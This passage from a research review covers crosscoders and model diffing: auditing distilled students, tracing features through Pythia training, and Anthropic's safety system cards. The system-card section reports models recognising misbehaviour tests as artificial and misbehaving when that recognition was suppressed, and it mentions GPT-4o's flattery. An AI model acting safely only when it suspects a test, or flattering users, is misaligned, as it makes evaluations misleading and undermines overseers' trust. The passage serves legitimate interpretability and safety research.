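An audit also misses any feature that its text never activates. Yu and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 512 tokens, but their students wrote answers of up to 7,168 tokens in training and up to 31,744 in the evaluation. A feature for returning to an assumption made 3,000 tokens earlier could not have fired in a 512-token sequence. Including some full-length answers would address this without lengthening every sequence.

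Using a single middle layer similarly limits an audit. Training three crosscoders, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the models' depth, would cover more of the network and help distinguish a missing feature from one that the student computes in a later layer than the teacher does.

### Following features through training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a student doesn't show when a feature appeared. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each crosscoder on 32 snapshots of one model, from its random starting weights to step 143,000. Each feature has one decoder vector per snapshot, and changes in the vector's length show when the feature forms, strengthens or fades.

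Most learned features started to form around step 1,000 and lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A feature's directions before and after the change around step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, so matching features across snapshots by direction alone would have failed to identify them as the same feature.

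This method would suit a student that starts from random weights. Some features exist in the random network and fade during training, so an auditor should not treat every lost feature as a lost ability. The crosscoder's training loss also penalizes the length of decoder vectors, which may shrink them and make features seem to appear later than they do.

If a student changes as little as the ones Yu and colleagues studied, decoder lengths would hardly change between checkpoints. Applying the swap readout to each saved checkpoint would be more sensitive and would not require a new crosscoder. Yu and colleagues analysed only the final checkpoint of each 279-step run, so we don't know whether any features changed during training and then changed back.

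Ge and colleagues also connected features to performance on specific tasks. They estimated how much feature $i$ contributes to a task score $m$, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, by multiplying the feature's activation by the score's sensitivity to it. Since the decoder adds $f_i\,d_i$ to the activation $x$, this estimate is

$$f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}=f_i\;d_i\cdot\nabla_x m$$

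In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing the few dozen most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features recovered it.

The same calculation could compare a teacher with its student. It would use each model's own direction and gradient, so the two models would not need the same width or coordinates. If a feature had equal decoder lengths in both models but a large contribution only in the teacher, the student would represent the feature but not use it for the task. None of the studies covered here tested this on a distilled student. The formula is also a linear approximation, so ablation would have to confirm the result.

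### Model diffing in developers' safety reports

Anthropic has used model diffing in its safety assessments, though with a simpler tool than a crosscoder and on snapshots of one model rather than a teacher and student. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, then measured which features became more or less active between an early snapshot and the final model.

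On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that rose most, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as artificial. On 100 such scenarios, the final model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said that it might be in a test. Suppressing directions related to this recognition made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour.

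The comparison therefore helped identify one reason the behavioural tests might make the model look safer than it is. But the effect depended on the test. Suppression led to misbehaviour in only a few percent of research sabotage scenarios and in no financial crime scenarios.

None of the most-changed features involved deception or secrecy. Anthropic warns that this does not rule out deception, because the experiments are far from conclusive. The SAE may also have missed features that formed after the snapshot the researchers trained it on.

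Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a similar comparison, in which researchers inspected the ten features that rose most on each set of prompts. Features for storytelling rose on tests about blackmail and sabotage. The model may have come to treat these scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the trend's significance is unclear. In 2026, Anthropic again cited internal evidence, reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

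In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet applied its cross-architecture crosscoder to frontier models. It suggested using the method to compare each updated model with its previous version, which might have revealed the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Such comparisons are prone to mirror features, so the method may need further work before it can make them reliably.
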